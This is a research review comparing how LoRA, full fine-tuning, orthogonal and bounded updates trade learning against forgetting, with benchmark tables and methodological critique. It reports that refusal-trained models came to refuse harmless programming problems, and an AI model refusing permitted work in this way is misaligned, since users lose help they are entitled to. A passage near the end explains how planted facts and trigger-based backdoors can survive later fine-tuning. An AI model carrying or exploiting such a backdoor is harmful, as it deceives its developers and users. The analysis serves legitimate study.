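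Tuning each method for its best target score doesn't make their side effects comparable, because near the peak the target score is often almost flat while forgetting rises steeply. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two combinations of learning rate and batch size. The gentler combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities. The method and data were the same, so a gap that large between two different methods could also come from settings alone.

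Li and colleagues' results include a similar pair of runs. Choosing the learning rate by accuracy gave 10⁻³ for rank-7 LoRA and 10⁻⁵ for rank-14 LoRA. The two models scored 83.1 and 83.2 percent on the mathematics test, but loss on general text rose about twelve times as much in the rank-7 model. Because the learning rates also differed, these two runs alone don't show that a higher rank protects old abilities.

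The range of learning rates tested also affects the comparison. For HRA, the method built from reflections, the best rate on Llama-3.1-8B was the highest one Li and colleagues had tried, at all three sizes. When they extended the range, the smallest version gained 2.5 points of accuracy and its forgetting rose by more than half. The original range had understated both how accurate HRA can be and how much forgetting it can cause.

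### Size, layers and training length

Updates of equal rank can have different numbers of trained parameters, and rotations may have no rank to match. Li and colleagues used LoRA at the unusual rank of 7 because its 17.66 million parameters nearly equal the 17.55 million of orthogonal fine-tuning with blocks of 32. But matching at one size may not be enough. When Huang and colleagues raised the block size from 32 to 64, the loss in general ability grew from 2.6 to 11.0 points, while the mathematics score fell slightly. They ran each version once, so chance may explain part of this, but comparisons at the two sizes would give very different impressions of the method.

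Matching parameter counts also doesn't control for where the parameters are. Thinking Machines found that LoRA on only the attention layers, with 250 million parameters, did worse than LoRA on only the MLP layers, with 240 million.

A fair comparison also depends on training length. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first, and learning speeds up as B grows. In preliminary evidence from Thinking Machines, LoRA's best learning rate was about 15 times that of full fine-tuning for runs under roughly 100 steps, so a ratio that is fair in a long run can be too low for LoRA in a short one. Larger batches also mean fewer steps when the number of passes through the data is fixed, and in some of Thinking Machines' experiments they hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, at every rank.

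Longer training can't always replace a higher learning rate. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a third pass through the data at a low rate helped slightly, but the model still learned less than it did in two passes at a higher rate.

### Checkpoints and seeds

The end of training is an arbitrary point at which to measure a method. Huang and colleagues scaled back the updates of finished models. For additive methods, they used W₀ + αΔW, with α between 0 and 1. For orthogonal fine-tuning, they shrank the matrix Q that generates the rotation, so that the result was still a rotation. Many of the finished models had moved too far from their original weights. Scaling one orthogonal update back to a setting of 0.4 raised its mathematics score from 46.9 to 48.1 and its general score from 44.4 to 47.5.

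Stopping training early didn't have the same effect as scaling back the update, because the checkpoints saved during training followed a different path from the scaled-back models. A fair comparison therefore needs the same rule for choosing checkpoints in both methods. If one method's update is scaled back, the other's should be too.

Repeating runs with different random seeds shows whether a difference between methods is larger than the variation between seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* uses a standard approximation, 2.8σ√(2/n), for the smallest difference that a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and n is the number of seeds per method. If the standard deviation is 2 points, a study with three seeds per method can detect a difference of about 4.6 points, and one with fifteen can detect about 2. Many reported differences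 are smaller than that. Li and colleagues point out that Huang and colleagues' main comparison has one run per configuration and a shared learning rate, so it can suggest a difference between methods but can't separate it from the effects of tuning and chance.

### What the side-effect measure covers

An otherwise fair comparison can miss damage that its tests don't measure. Joshi and colleagues tested nine kinds of ability and found that most of the losses came from tasks where the model has to write something (code, mathematics, following instructions, and responding to harmful prompts). Scores on tests with fixed answer options, such as MMLU, stayed comparatively stable. Two methods could therefore score the same on multiple-choice tests even if one had done much more damage to the model's ability to write usable answers. None of the nine tests includes the open-ended questions that researchers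 use to detect emergent misalignment.

The choice of measure can also change which method appears to have fewer side effects. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an image generator, LoRA changed unrelated images less than orthogonal fine-tuning did, but orthogonal fine-tuning usually did better on a loss that tests the generator's individual denoising steps.

Weight changes and training loss don't offer an obvious way to compare updates fairly. Joshi and colleagues tracked several measures of how far the weights had moved, along with the loss on the new task, and found no noticeable difference between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't.

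### What published comparisons control

Li and colleagues reviewed the papers behind the methods in Hugging Face's PEFT, a widely used library for efficient fine-tuning. Of these 70 papers, 64 compared a new method with a trained baseline. These are not the same 64 papers as in Lee and colleagues' survey. Li and colleagues credited a paper with a control if at least one of its main comparisons met that control's definition.

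| Control | Documented | Clearly not met | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparable conditions | 25 | 10 | 29 |
| Repeated runs of both methods, with uncertainty | 9 | 5 | 50 |
| Learning rate chosen for each method by separate validation | 7 | 4 | 53 |
| Learning rates tried, stated for both methods | 13 | 0 | 51 |

A fair comparison uses the same starting model and data, similar training exposure, and matched layers and parameter budgets where matching makes sense. Of the 64 papers, 63 documented the first of these and 62 the second, so most of the gaps are in the others. No comparison in the review met all four controls.

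The many "unclear" entries limit what we can conclude from this. Some authors may have repeated their runs or tuned both methods without reporting it, and the review doesn't estimate how better controls would have changed the rankings. It also relied on two AI-assisted readings of each paper, which could share the same errors. A software library is not a representative sample of the field. Still, a reader usually can't tell from these papers whether a reported advantage comes from the method or from its settings.

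### Conditions for useful evidence

To show that the form of an update changes its side effects, a study should meet four conditions:

1. It compares side effects at similar target performance, preferably along a frontier, after trying several learning rates for each method.
2. Both methods start from the same model and use the same data, comparable training and the same layers, with matched parameter budgets or a range of budgets for each. Full fine-tuning can't meet the budget condition, so studies that include it should test LoRA at several ranks.
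3. It repeats the runs often enough to tell the difference from seed noise, and chooses settings and checkpoints by one rule, on data separate from the final test.
4. Its tests cover the behavior in question, including written answers if the claim is about abilities in general.

A study that doesn't meet every condition for a fair comparison can still be informative if the likely bias runs against its result. For example, if one method learns more than another and also forgets less, its better retention can't be explained by learning less, even if the study doesn't show the full trade-off curve between learning and forgetting. But the difference could still be due to a poorly chosen learning rate for the other method.

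## Does LoRA disturb a model less than full fine-tuning?

LoRA has a reputation for preserving a model's old abilities better than full fine-tuning does, largely because of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024). The main difficulty in comparing the two methods is that LoRA also learns less, and a method that teaches the model less will usually damage it less too.

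### The original comparison

Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on code and on mathematics. For each subject they tried continued pretraining, on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text, and instruction tuning, on 73 to 103 million tokens of questions with answers. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, after searching for a good learning rate for each method. They measured learning with programming problems (HumanEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K), and retention with the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

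After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the fully fine-tuned model solved 26.3 percent of the programming problems and scored 54.5 percent on tests of its old abilities. The model trained with LoRA at rank 256 solved 22.4 percent and scored 61.7 percent. At rank 16, it solved 16.2 percent and scored 63.5 percent.

Biderman and colleagues asked whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning at the same target score, or whether both methods follow the same curve of forgetting against target score and LoRA just stops earlier on it. The table pairs runs from their study that reached similar target scores.

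| Training | LoRA (rank 256): target | LoRA: old abilities | Full: target | Full: old abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 22.4 | 61.7 | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.8 | 63.1 | 49.7 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 20.3 | 62.0 | 22.4 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 62.5 | 59.9 | 64.1 | 59.9 |

In continued pretraining on code, full fine-tuning needed 4 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that LoRA reached after 20 billion. When the models are compared at these matched scores, LoRA's retention advantage shrinks from 7.2 points to 1.8. In mathematics, full fine-tuning learned slightly more than LoRA and retained at least as much.

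LoRA has a large advantage only in instruction tuning on code. That advantage can't be explained by LoRA learning less, because after four passes through the data it scored higher than full fine-tuning on both the programming problems (49.8 against 47.0) and the old abilities (63.1 against 51.2).

The learning rate could still explain it. The search chose the rate with the highest target score, which for full fine-tuning on the code instructions was 5 × 10⁻⁵, five times the best rate on mathematics. Two other rates came within 10 percent of the best code score. Training at a lower rate might have reduced programming skill a little and preserved much more of the model's other abilities, as happened with tool use in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

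The comparison also depends on training length. On a broad mixture of chat, mathematics and code, full fine-tuning did best on every measure after two passes, including retention (66.0 percent, against 64.9 to 65.3 for LoRA), but it had the lowest retention after six passes.

Biderman and colleagues also measured whether fine-tuning made a model's solutions less varied, a side effect that accuracy scores don't measure. They had each model write 50 solutions to every programming problem and counted the distinct ones. Full fine-tuning reduced the variety most, and LoRA fell between it and the original model.

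### Low forgetting with little learning

A newer study, Pandey's *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), reports a much larger gap. Pandey trained the small language model BERT-base on four classification tasks in a row: entailment, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability and sentiment. Pandey measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on an earlier task between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. Over five seeds, forgetting averaged 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with rank-8 LoRA.

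But full fine-tuning still finished with the higher average accuracy, 64.5 percent against 59.5. We can roughly estimate each model's average accuracy right after training on each task by adding three quarters of its average forgetting to its final accuracy, since only three of the four tasks could be forgotten. This gives about 79 percent for full fine-tuning and 60 percent for LoRA. A model that always gave each task's most common answer would also average about 60 percent, so the LoRA model may have learned almost nothing that it could forget.

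LoRA probably learned so little here because the learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both methods. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends 3 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning and 10⁻³ for LoRA, based on much larger models. In its experiments, LoRA recovered a median of 98 percent of full fine-tuning's improvement, so LoRA can learn more than it did here.

One of Pandey's follow-up experiments fits this reading. When two more tasks were added to the sequence, LoRA's average forgetting was still 5.6 points, but accuracy on the paraphrase task fell by about 36 points. Roughly 68 percent of the sentence pairs in that test are paraphrases, so a model that switched from always answering "yes" to always answering "no" would fall from about 68 percent accuracy to about 32 percent, a drop of similar size.

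Pandey argues instead that freezing most of the model protects the old tasks. Forgetting was 13.2 points with 93.0 percent of the parameters frozen, 5.2 points with 95.1 percent frozen, and 3.1 points when only the final classifier could learn. Rank-8 LoRA, at 2.6 points, was close to the classifier-only model. This is good evidence that low rank isn't needed for low forgetting. But Pandey reports forgetting without accuracy, so we can't tell whether freezing protected the old tasks or the model failed to learn.

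### The effect of the optimizer

The choice of optimizer can change the comparison as much as the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* tested each combination of the two choices on Llama 2-7B, with a learning-rate search for each combination and three seeds. The models were trained on mathematics and then evaluated on commonsense tests, on which the original model scored 63.5 percent.

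| Method | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Full, Adam | 61.7 | 56.8 |
| Full, Muon | 57.4 | 55.4 |
| LoRA (rank 8), Adam | 59.6 | 57.7 |
| LoRA (rank 8), Muon | 59.6 | 56.9 |

With Adam, LoRA scored 0.9 points higher than full fine-tuning on retention but 2 points lower on learning. With Muon, it scored 1.5 points higher on retention and 2.2 points higher on learning. Whether LoRA involved a trade-off therefore depended on the optimizer. Switching full fine-tuning from Adam to Muon lowered retention by 1.4 points, more than the 0.9-point retention gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning under Adam.

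Many different updates can fit the same training data, and the optimizer affects which one training finds. In a small example that follows from two theorems in the paper, a single row of weights starts at zero and is trained to turn the input (2, 1) into the output 1. A simplified version of Adam, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry, ends at the weights (1/3, 1/3), while Muon ends at (0.4, 0.2). Both solutions fit the training example perfectly, and neither update was restricted in form. But for the unrelated input (1, −2), the first solution outputs −1/3 and the second outputs 0.

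Muon has the smaller side effect in this example, where there is no pretrained knowledge to damage. In a large weight matrix, Muon makes each step nearly equally strong in all its singular directions, so the weights move about as much in directions that barely matter for the new task as in the important ones. The paper attributes Muon's extra forgetting to a mismatch between these steps and the structure Adam gave the weights during pretraining. In full fine-tuning on mathematics and code, Muon turned the weights 5.6 to 7.4 times as far from their original direction as Adam did, measured by cosine distance. Under LoRA, Muon turned them less than Adam did.

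The effect of rank also depended on the optimizer, so a lower rank does not always reduce forgetting. At a fixed learning rate, forgetting in LoRA with Adam increased steadily with rank. With Muon, it decreased until the rank reached between 32 and 64, then increased rapidly.

### Refusal training and lost reasoning

LoRA looks most promising when the target behavior is simple and the ability that training might damage is complex. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) studied models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Teaching such models to refuse harmful requests often makes them worse at reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax.

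They trained three models derived from DeepSeek-R1, two based on Qwen (7B and 14B) and one on Llama (8B), to refuse harmful requests. The LoRA updates had rank 1 and changed only the MLP layers. A judge model then checked the responses to 310 harmful requests, and other tests covered competition mathematics, science and programming.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman plotted safety against reasoning after every pass through the data. On all three models, LoRA reached about the same safety as full fine-tuning and kept reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops on some tests. Full fine-tuning reduced reasoning considerably more. They report these results as plots, so the match in safety is approximate.

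Some of the apparent loss of reasoning was refusal that had spread to harmless questions. The fully fine-tuned models often refused to solve programming problems. A standard version of the test hides these refusals because it supplies the opening words of a solution, which pushes the model to write code. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed those words, so refusals lowered the scores. The refusals are a real side effect, but the lower scores don't prove that the models had lost the ability to program.

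The proposed explanation is that refusal needs only a few directions in the weights, whereas full fine-tuning changes many. In a simplified linear model, the old and new tasks use perpendicular sets of inputs, with a little noise. When full fine-tuning runs until it converges, the model learns to ignore every direction that contains only noise in the new data. These include all the directions the old task used, so the model forgets the old task completely.

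If the new task needs only k of the r directions that LoRA can change, training spends the other r − k on removing the strongest parts of the old task. The resulting loss on the old task is at most about

C(r − k)/d,

where C is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. The number d measures how widely the old task is spread across directions, and equals the squared Frobenius norm of its weight matrix divided by the squared spectral norm. With r = 4, k = 1 and d = 100, the damage is at most about 3 percent of C. At rank 1 there are no spare directions, which fits the finding that rank 1 was enough.

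This result depends largely on the assumption that training converges. The noise is weak, so full fine-tuning would erase the old task slowly, and a run that stopped early could keep most of it.

The theory predicts that LoRA should lose its advantage when the old ability is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman repeated the refusal training on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, measuring side effects with instruction-following tasks, and LoRA no longer offered a good trade-off. But this model is also much smaller than the others, so its size could also explain the result.

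Both methods used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is low for LoRA, with ten passes over the data for LoRA and five for full fine-tuning. Matching the methods on safety is only a limited help, because refusal scores near their maximum don't measure how much more one method has changed the model. Full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate or fewer passes might have avoided some of the damage.

### What remains at equal learning

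Other studies compare LoRA and full fine-tuning at similar target scores, and their results disagree. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train the language model RoBERTa-base to equivalent accuracy on six classification tasks. Full fine-tuning caused more forgetting on every task. But with some choices of LoRA's scale α and learning rate, LoRA caused more, even with nearly identical accuracy on the new task. LoRA also tended to cause more forgetting when they trained models on several tasks in sequence, the opposite of Pandey's result. They attribute LoRA's forgetting to strong new singular vectors in the weights.

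LoRA had a larger advantage in an experiment on images. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2 percent accuracy and kept 41.2 percent of the model's earlier accuracy on everyday objects. LoRA reached 95.2 percent and kept 86.4 percent. Lowering the learning rate helped full fine-tuning, but even at the lowest of four rates it kept only 55.0 percent. Testing four rates gives better evidence than testing one, although a still lower rate might have narrowed the gap further. When the task was classifying traffic signs, LoRA kept 67.2 percent and full fine-tuning kept 7.0 percent, but LoRA was 13.8 points less accurate on the signs, so that result is weak evidence of how the methods compare when they learn a task equally well.

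*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found no advantage for LoRA. It taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the answers to questions from four datasets and counted how many answers the model learned and forgot. In total, the model learned 549 answers and forgot 703 with full fine-tuning, and learned 551 and forgot 705 with LoRA. These runs used plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam, and applied LoRA only to the attention layers, so the result may not carry over to more typical training.

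Even within one study, which method causes more forgetting can depend on the dataset. In *Least but not Last* (2026), LoRA and full fine-tuning reached almost the same accuracy on one dataset (92.95 and 92.93 percent), but LoRA caused slightly more forgetting (6.62 against 5.30). On another dataset, LoRA was 2.5 points more accurate and caused less forgetting (0.43 against 2.69).

*Optimizer-Model Consistency* offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. Its experiments on GPT-2 reproduced Biderman and colleagues' result that LoRA learns less and forgets less when each method used only the learning rate that gave its best score on the target task. When the experiments covered a range of learning rates, full fine-tuning could also learn less and forget less, and there was always a full fine-tuning checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. These runs used the same optimizer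 as pretraining, a choice that favors full fine-tuning, and GPT-2 is a small, old model.

LoRA's advantage therefore shrinks a lot when both methods learn the same amount, and sometimes it disappears or reverses. In ordinary use, a low-rank LoRA run will probably disturb a model less than a full fine-tuning run at the best learning rate for the target. Much of that protection comes from gentler training, and full fine-tuning can get part of it by using a lower learning rate. The results on code instructions, satellite images and refusal suggest that LoRA sometimes protects more than gentler training alone would, but a better-tuned full run might have matched LoRA in each case. LoRA also lost more per point gained in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, and it can do worse than full fine-tuning on emergent misalignment.

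### What survives later fine-tuning

Preserving old behavior is useful only if that behavior is worth keeping. If a developer corrects some facts in a model and a customer then fine-tunes it for another purpose, the fine-tuning should preserve the corrections. But if someone had planted false facts in the model instead, it would be better for the fine-tuning to erase them.

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in several models and then fine-tuned the models on commonsense reasoning. On the question-answering dataset zsRE, the success rate of the edits fell by an average of 38.10 percent after full fine-tuning and 28.71 percent after LoRA. (The underlying success rates suggest that the paper swapped its columns for LoRA and the variant DoRA. LoRA's average would then be 29.88 percent, which hardly changes the comparison.)

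The averages combine opposite results from different models. The table shows the percentage of successful edits after MEMIT, an editing method, inserted 10,000 facts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 62.6 | 20.3 | 63.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | 48.6 | 48.6 | 14.0 |

Cheng and colleagues found that LoRA left the edits in Llama 2 intact, while full fine-tuning erased most of them. In GPT-J and GPT2-XL, LoRA erased far more edits than full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning erased more edits on average across the models, but only because of Llama 2. The researchers took their training settings from earlier papers and didn't ensure that the models learned the same amount under both methods, so the differences between models could partly reflect how well the settings suited each one.

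Backdoors are a more serious case. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary fine-tuning data don't contain the trigger, so training doesn't directly target the response to it. The backdoor disappears only if the update happens to disturb it, or if the developer knows enough to train against it. LoRA can leave a backdoor in place for the same reason it can preserve useful abilities. Full fine-tuning isn't a dependable remedy either, since it left most of the edits in GPT-J in place.

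## Do orthogonal and bounded updates preserve more than LoRA?

Some fine-tuning methods restrict an update in ways that LoRA doesn't. Orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) rotates the weights, bounded updates limit the size of the change, and some newer methods keep training away from each matrix's strongest directions. Their developers hope that these restrictions protect old abilities better than low rank does. Researchers have tested rotations the most, with conflicting results.

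### The case for rotations

OFT's best results come from the benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in May 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and, separately, on medicine. The table shows how many points each model gained on its target and how its general score changed.

| Method | Trained parameters (millions) | Mathematics: target | Mathematics: general | Medicine: target | Medicine: general |
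|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7,610 | +15.3 | −12.7 | +7.3 | −12.6 |
| OFT, block size 16 | 8.5 | +7.0 | −4.4 | −0.2 | −1.9 |
| OFT, block size 32 | 17.6 | +11.6 | −2.6 | +2.3 | −4.6 |
| OFT, block size 64 | 35.7 | +10.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 | −7.9 |
| OFT, block size 128 | 71.9 | +12.5 | −10.0 | +6.0 | −10.1 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 | +7.0 | −5.3 | +0.8 | −10.6 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | +7.2 | −7.8 | +1.6 | −10.9 |
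| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 | +9.6 | −12.1 | +1.5 | −12.1 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | +10.1 | −8.8 | +3.1 | −11.5 |

On mathematics, OFT with block size 32 gained 4.5 more points than rank-8 LoRA and lost 5.2 fewer, with slightly fewer trained parameters. Its smaller loss can't be due to learning less or to a lucky run. Zhao and colleagues repeated this configuration three times, and the general score averaged 44.33 with a standard deviation of 0.07, compared with 44.37 in the original run.

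The evidence that OFT preserves more than LoRA is weaker at the other block sizes. In mathematics, OFT with block size 16 reached the same score as rank-4 LoRA and lost only 0.9 points less. With block size 64, OFT gained 0.9 points more than rank-32 LoRA but lost 2.2 points more. In medicine, however, these last two configurations gained nearly the same amount, and OFT lost 3.6 points less.

Much of the variation in the mathematics results comes from a single test of factual questions, Natural Questions. The score on this test fell from 24.7 percent at block size 32 to 2.8 percent at block size 64, which accounts for 7.3 of the 8.4 points lost in the general score. LoRA's score on the same test also varied widely, from 19.4 percent at rank 4 to 3.8 at rank 16 and 13.8 at rank 32. A model doesn't usually lose nearly all its factual knowledge while its reasoning score falls by a point, so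 these drops may partly reflect a change in how the model phrases its answers.

Huang and colleagues ran six more tests, covering programming, common sense, knowledge and school mathematics. After mathematics training, OFT with block size 32 averaged 60.0 percent on these tests, compared with 57.8 for full fine-tuning and 58.9 for the LoRA variant DoRA. OFT led full fine-tuning by about 2 points here, but by 10 on the main general score. OFT did not preserve the ability to answer MMLU questions in the expected format. It scored 28.9 on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent, while full fine-tuning scored 29.7 and VeRA, which had learned much less mathematics, scored 50.3.

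The results on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct are weaker still. OFT with block size 32 raised the mathematics score from 27.8 to 30.6 percent but lost 12.3 points of general ability. Full fine-tuning reached 33.9 percent and lost 13.2 points, so it gained about twice as much in mathematics and lost about one point more in general ability. LoRA ended below its starting mathematics score at every rank, which suggests a bad training setup for LoRA and makes the comparison with OFT hard to interpret.

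Scaling back the updates after training improved both scores for LoRA as well as OFT. Later layers often change much more than early ones, so one procedure shrinks every layer's update to the strength of the layer that changed least. This raised rank-8 LoRA's mathematics score from 42.5 to 44.9 and its general score from 39.2 to 43.1. OFT's mathematics score rose from 46.9 to 47.8 and its general score from 44.4 to 46.9. OFT stayed ahead, but its lead in the general score shrank from 5.2 points to 3.8. Some of the original gap therefore came from how much training had changed each model.

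### The same question with tuned learning rates

In October 2026, Li and colleagues reported a different ranking. They compared six methods, each with its own tuned learning rate, in twelve settings: six in mathematics, two in programming and four with an image generator. LoRA caused the least forgetting in nine of the settings. OFT and HRA, the method built from reflections, each caused the least in one. On a scale from 1 (least forgetting) to 6 (most), LoRA's average rank was 1.6, HRA's 3.4 and OFT's 4.6. Only PiSSA, at 5.3, did worse than OFT.

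This ranking doesn't depend on one lucky choice of learning rate. When Li and colleagues chose each rate using two of the three seeds and measured forgetting on the third, LoRA still caused the least forgetting in eight settings.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the mathematics results for LoRA and OFT are closer than the overall ranking suggests. At the two smaller sizes, the loss on Wikipedia text rose by 0.029 and 0.037 with LoRA, and by 0.037 and 0.074 with OFT. OFT did better at the largest size, where the loss rose by 0.037, compared with 0.049 for LoRA. Their accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other at every size. When the researchers pooled all the learning rates and sizes they tried, many of the best trade-offs on this model came from OFT and none came from PiSSA.

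The programming results favor LoRA more clearly. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test the model on writing short programs. The table gives the rise in loss in thousandths.

| Method | Qwen: HumanEval+ | Qwen: MBPP+ | Qwen: rise in loss | Llama: HumanEval+ | Llama: MBPP+ | Llama: rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.2 | 64.0 | 0 | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 52.2 | 64.3 | 1.6 | 37.0 | 54.8 | 10.7 |
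| DoRA | 52.6 | 64.4 | 1.9 | 37.8 | 56.1 | 13.5 |
| HRA | 51.8 | 64.5 | 2.9 | 35.6 | 55.6 | 15.1 |
| MiLoRA | 51.0 | 64.0 | 3.1 | 37.8 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| OFT | 51.8 | 64.6 | 2.2 | 39.0 | 54.4 | 25.0 |
| PiSSA | 52.4 | 63.9 | 4.3 | 40.5 | 53.9 | 43.0 |

No method improved Qwen by more than 1.5 points on either test, so the Qwen columns mostly compare models that learned very little. Llama learned more. On Llama, OFT scored 2 points higher than LoRA on one test and slightly lower on the other, while its loss rose more than twice as much. DoRA beat LoRA on both tests but forgot slightly more. All of these increases in loss are mild, however. Even PiSSA's rise of 0.043 lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by only about 4 percent.

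OFT did worst with the image generator. Li and colleagues trained FLUX.2, a text-to-image model, to depict 28 specific objects, using three photographs of each. They then compared its pictures for unrelated prompts, such as an astronaut riding a horse, with the original model's. In the table, likeness is the similarity to held-out photographs of the object. Drift is the change in the unrelated pictures, where 0 means no change and 50 means the two pictures' features have zero similarity. Each row compares two updates with about the same number of trained parameters.

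| LoRA rank / OFT block size | LoRA: likeness | LoRA: drift | OFT: likeness | OFT: drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / 32 | 73.0 | 12.1 | 73.4 | 17.3 |
| 8 / 64 | 73.9 | 11.4 | 73.6 | 19.2 |
| 16 / 128 | 71.9 | 10.7 | 73.4 | 43.6 |
| 32 / 256 | 72.8 | 16.1 | 74.1 | 44.9 |

The methods learned the objects about equally well, but with large blocks OFT almost completely changed the unrelated pictures. A separate score for how well the pictures matched their prompts fell to about 12, compared with 25 to 26 for LoRA at most sizes. The learning rate doesn't easily explain this, because at the largest size OFT's rate was half of LoRA's and OFT still caused more drift for all 28 objects.

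Larger blocks let a rotation mix more inputs, which may explain why larger blocks did so much damage. The pattern was less regular in the language experiments. In the Llama mathematics experiment, OFT caused more forgetting with block size 64 than with 128, but the run with block size 64 also used a learning rate three times as high.

### Why the two studies disagree

Huang and colleagues may have used too high a learning rate for LoRA and PiSSA. They trained all the parameter-efficient methods, including LoRA and OFT, at 2 × 10⁻⁴. When Li and colleagues tuned the rates for the same model on mathematics, OFT's best rates were between 1 × 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the shared rate is about right for OFT. But LoRA's best rates at the two larger sizes were only 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, and PiSSA's was 3 × 10⁻⁵ at every size. The shared rate could therefore have made the LoRA and PiSSA updates too large,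 which would fit the finding that LoRA improved on both scores when its update shrank.

But the best learning rates don't transfer directly between the studies. Huang's group used batches eight times as large, and larger batches usually allow higher rates. On Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA and OFT also had the same best rate at the two smaller sizes, so a shared rate doesn't always favor OFT.

The two studies agree in the setting where they overlap most. With Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics and roughly 18 million trained parameters, Li and colleagues also found that OFT caused less forgetting than LoRA. Loss rose by 0.011 with OFT and by 0.024 with LoRA. But the rank-7 LoRA in this comparison used an unusually high learning rate of 10⁻³, which probably explains OFT's advantage.

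The amount of training differed too. In Huang and colleagues' benchmark, the model went through 50,000 mathematics problems four times, with worked answers of up to 8,192 tokens. In the later study, it went through 20,000 problems once, with answers of up to 768 tokens, so it processed a tenth as many examples, and much shorter ones. Rotations might help mainly in long training on unfamiliar answers, where the model can forget more. Neither study tests this, because neither tuned the learning rates for such a run.

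The two studies might also conflict because they measure retention differently. One scores answers the model writes, while the other measures how well it predicts existing text. A rotation could in principle preserve the first ability better than the second. In the image experiments, though, OFT's advantage was in predicting denoising steps and not in the finished pictures, which suggests the opposite. Images and text may differ in this respect, but nothing so far shows that the choice of measure explains the conflict.

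Three of the benchmark's seven authors helped develop OFT, and developers usually know how to set up their own method well. Another author developed MiSS, which did poorly, so the benchmark didn't favor all of its authors' methods. One of the later study's authors had earlier helped develop a LoRA variant that the study didn't test.

For runs of ordinary length, the later study is better evidence because it tuned each method and repeated every run. It gives no reason to expect OFT to forget less than a well-tuned LoRA. Still, in the earlier study, one OFT configuration repeatedly learned a lot of mathematics while losing little general ability. It is unknown whether LoRA could do the same on that data with a better learning rate.

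### How much does exact rotation matter?

In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues provided better evidence that rotations protect a model for the reason the developers of rotation methods give. Their method multiplies the weights by I + S. Whenever S grows past a limit, the method replaces I + S with the nearest exact rotation and restarts S at zero.

Switching off this correction leaves the model, the data and the number of trained parameters the same, which makes the comparison clean. The table shows averages over three runs on Huang and colleagues' mathematics task. The original model scored 35.3 on mathematics and 47.0 on the general tests.

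| Version | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| OFT, block size 32 | 46.8 | 44.3 |
| I + S, corrected at the limit | 47.2 | 44.6 |
| I + S, corrected once per pass through the data | 47.1 | 44.5 |
| I + S, never corrected | 43.8 | 33.6 |

Without correction, the model learned less and lost about 11 points more of its general ability. This may be because the matrix I + S can lengthen an input by a factor of up to √(1 + s²), where s is the spectral norm of S. The maximum increase in length is 0.5 percent for s = 0.1 but 28 percent for s = 0.8, and without correction nothing limits s.

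Converting the trained matrix to an exact rotation recovered only 0.24 of the lost points, so most of the damage came from the rotation learned in training. A model can therefore keep its singular values exactly and still forget a great deal.

Keeping the update very close to a rotation didn't seem to matter much. Correcting once per pass did almost as well as correcting at the limit, which happened about 40 times per run. But each correction also restarts S from zero, which changes later training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of staying close to a rotation.

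These results compare rotations with a failed version of the same method, so they provide little evidence about LoRA. The LoRA scores that Zhao and colleagues list for this benchmark still come from single runs under the original protocol. They did search for learning rates on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, where their method beat LoRA by an average of 2.0 points over five seeds. GLUE scores measure how well a model learns the target tasks, so this result shows that restricting updates to rotations need not impair learning, but not that it reduces forgetting.

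### Staying away from the strongest directions

Another approach leaves the strongest singular directions of each matrix unchanged, on MiLoRA's assumption that they hold the most important knowledge. Li and colleagues found some support for this. For all six methods, restoring each matrix's original strongest singular vectors after training reduced forgetting more than restoring weaker ones. Restoring the strongest vectors also lowered LoRA's mathematics score by about 27 points on Llama, but by only 1 point on Qwen. The new skill may therefore depend on changes to the strong directions in some models.

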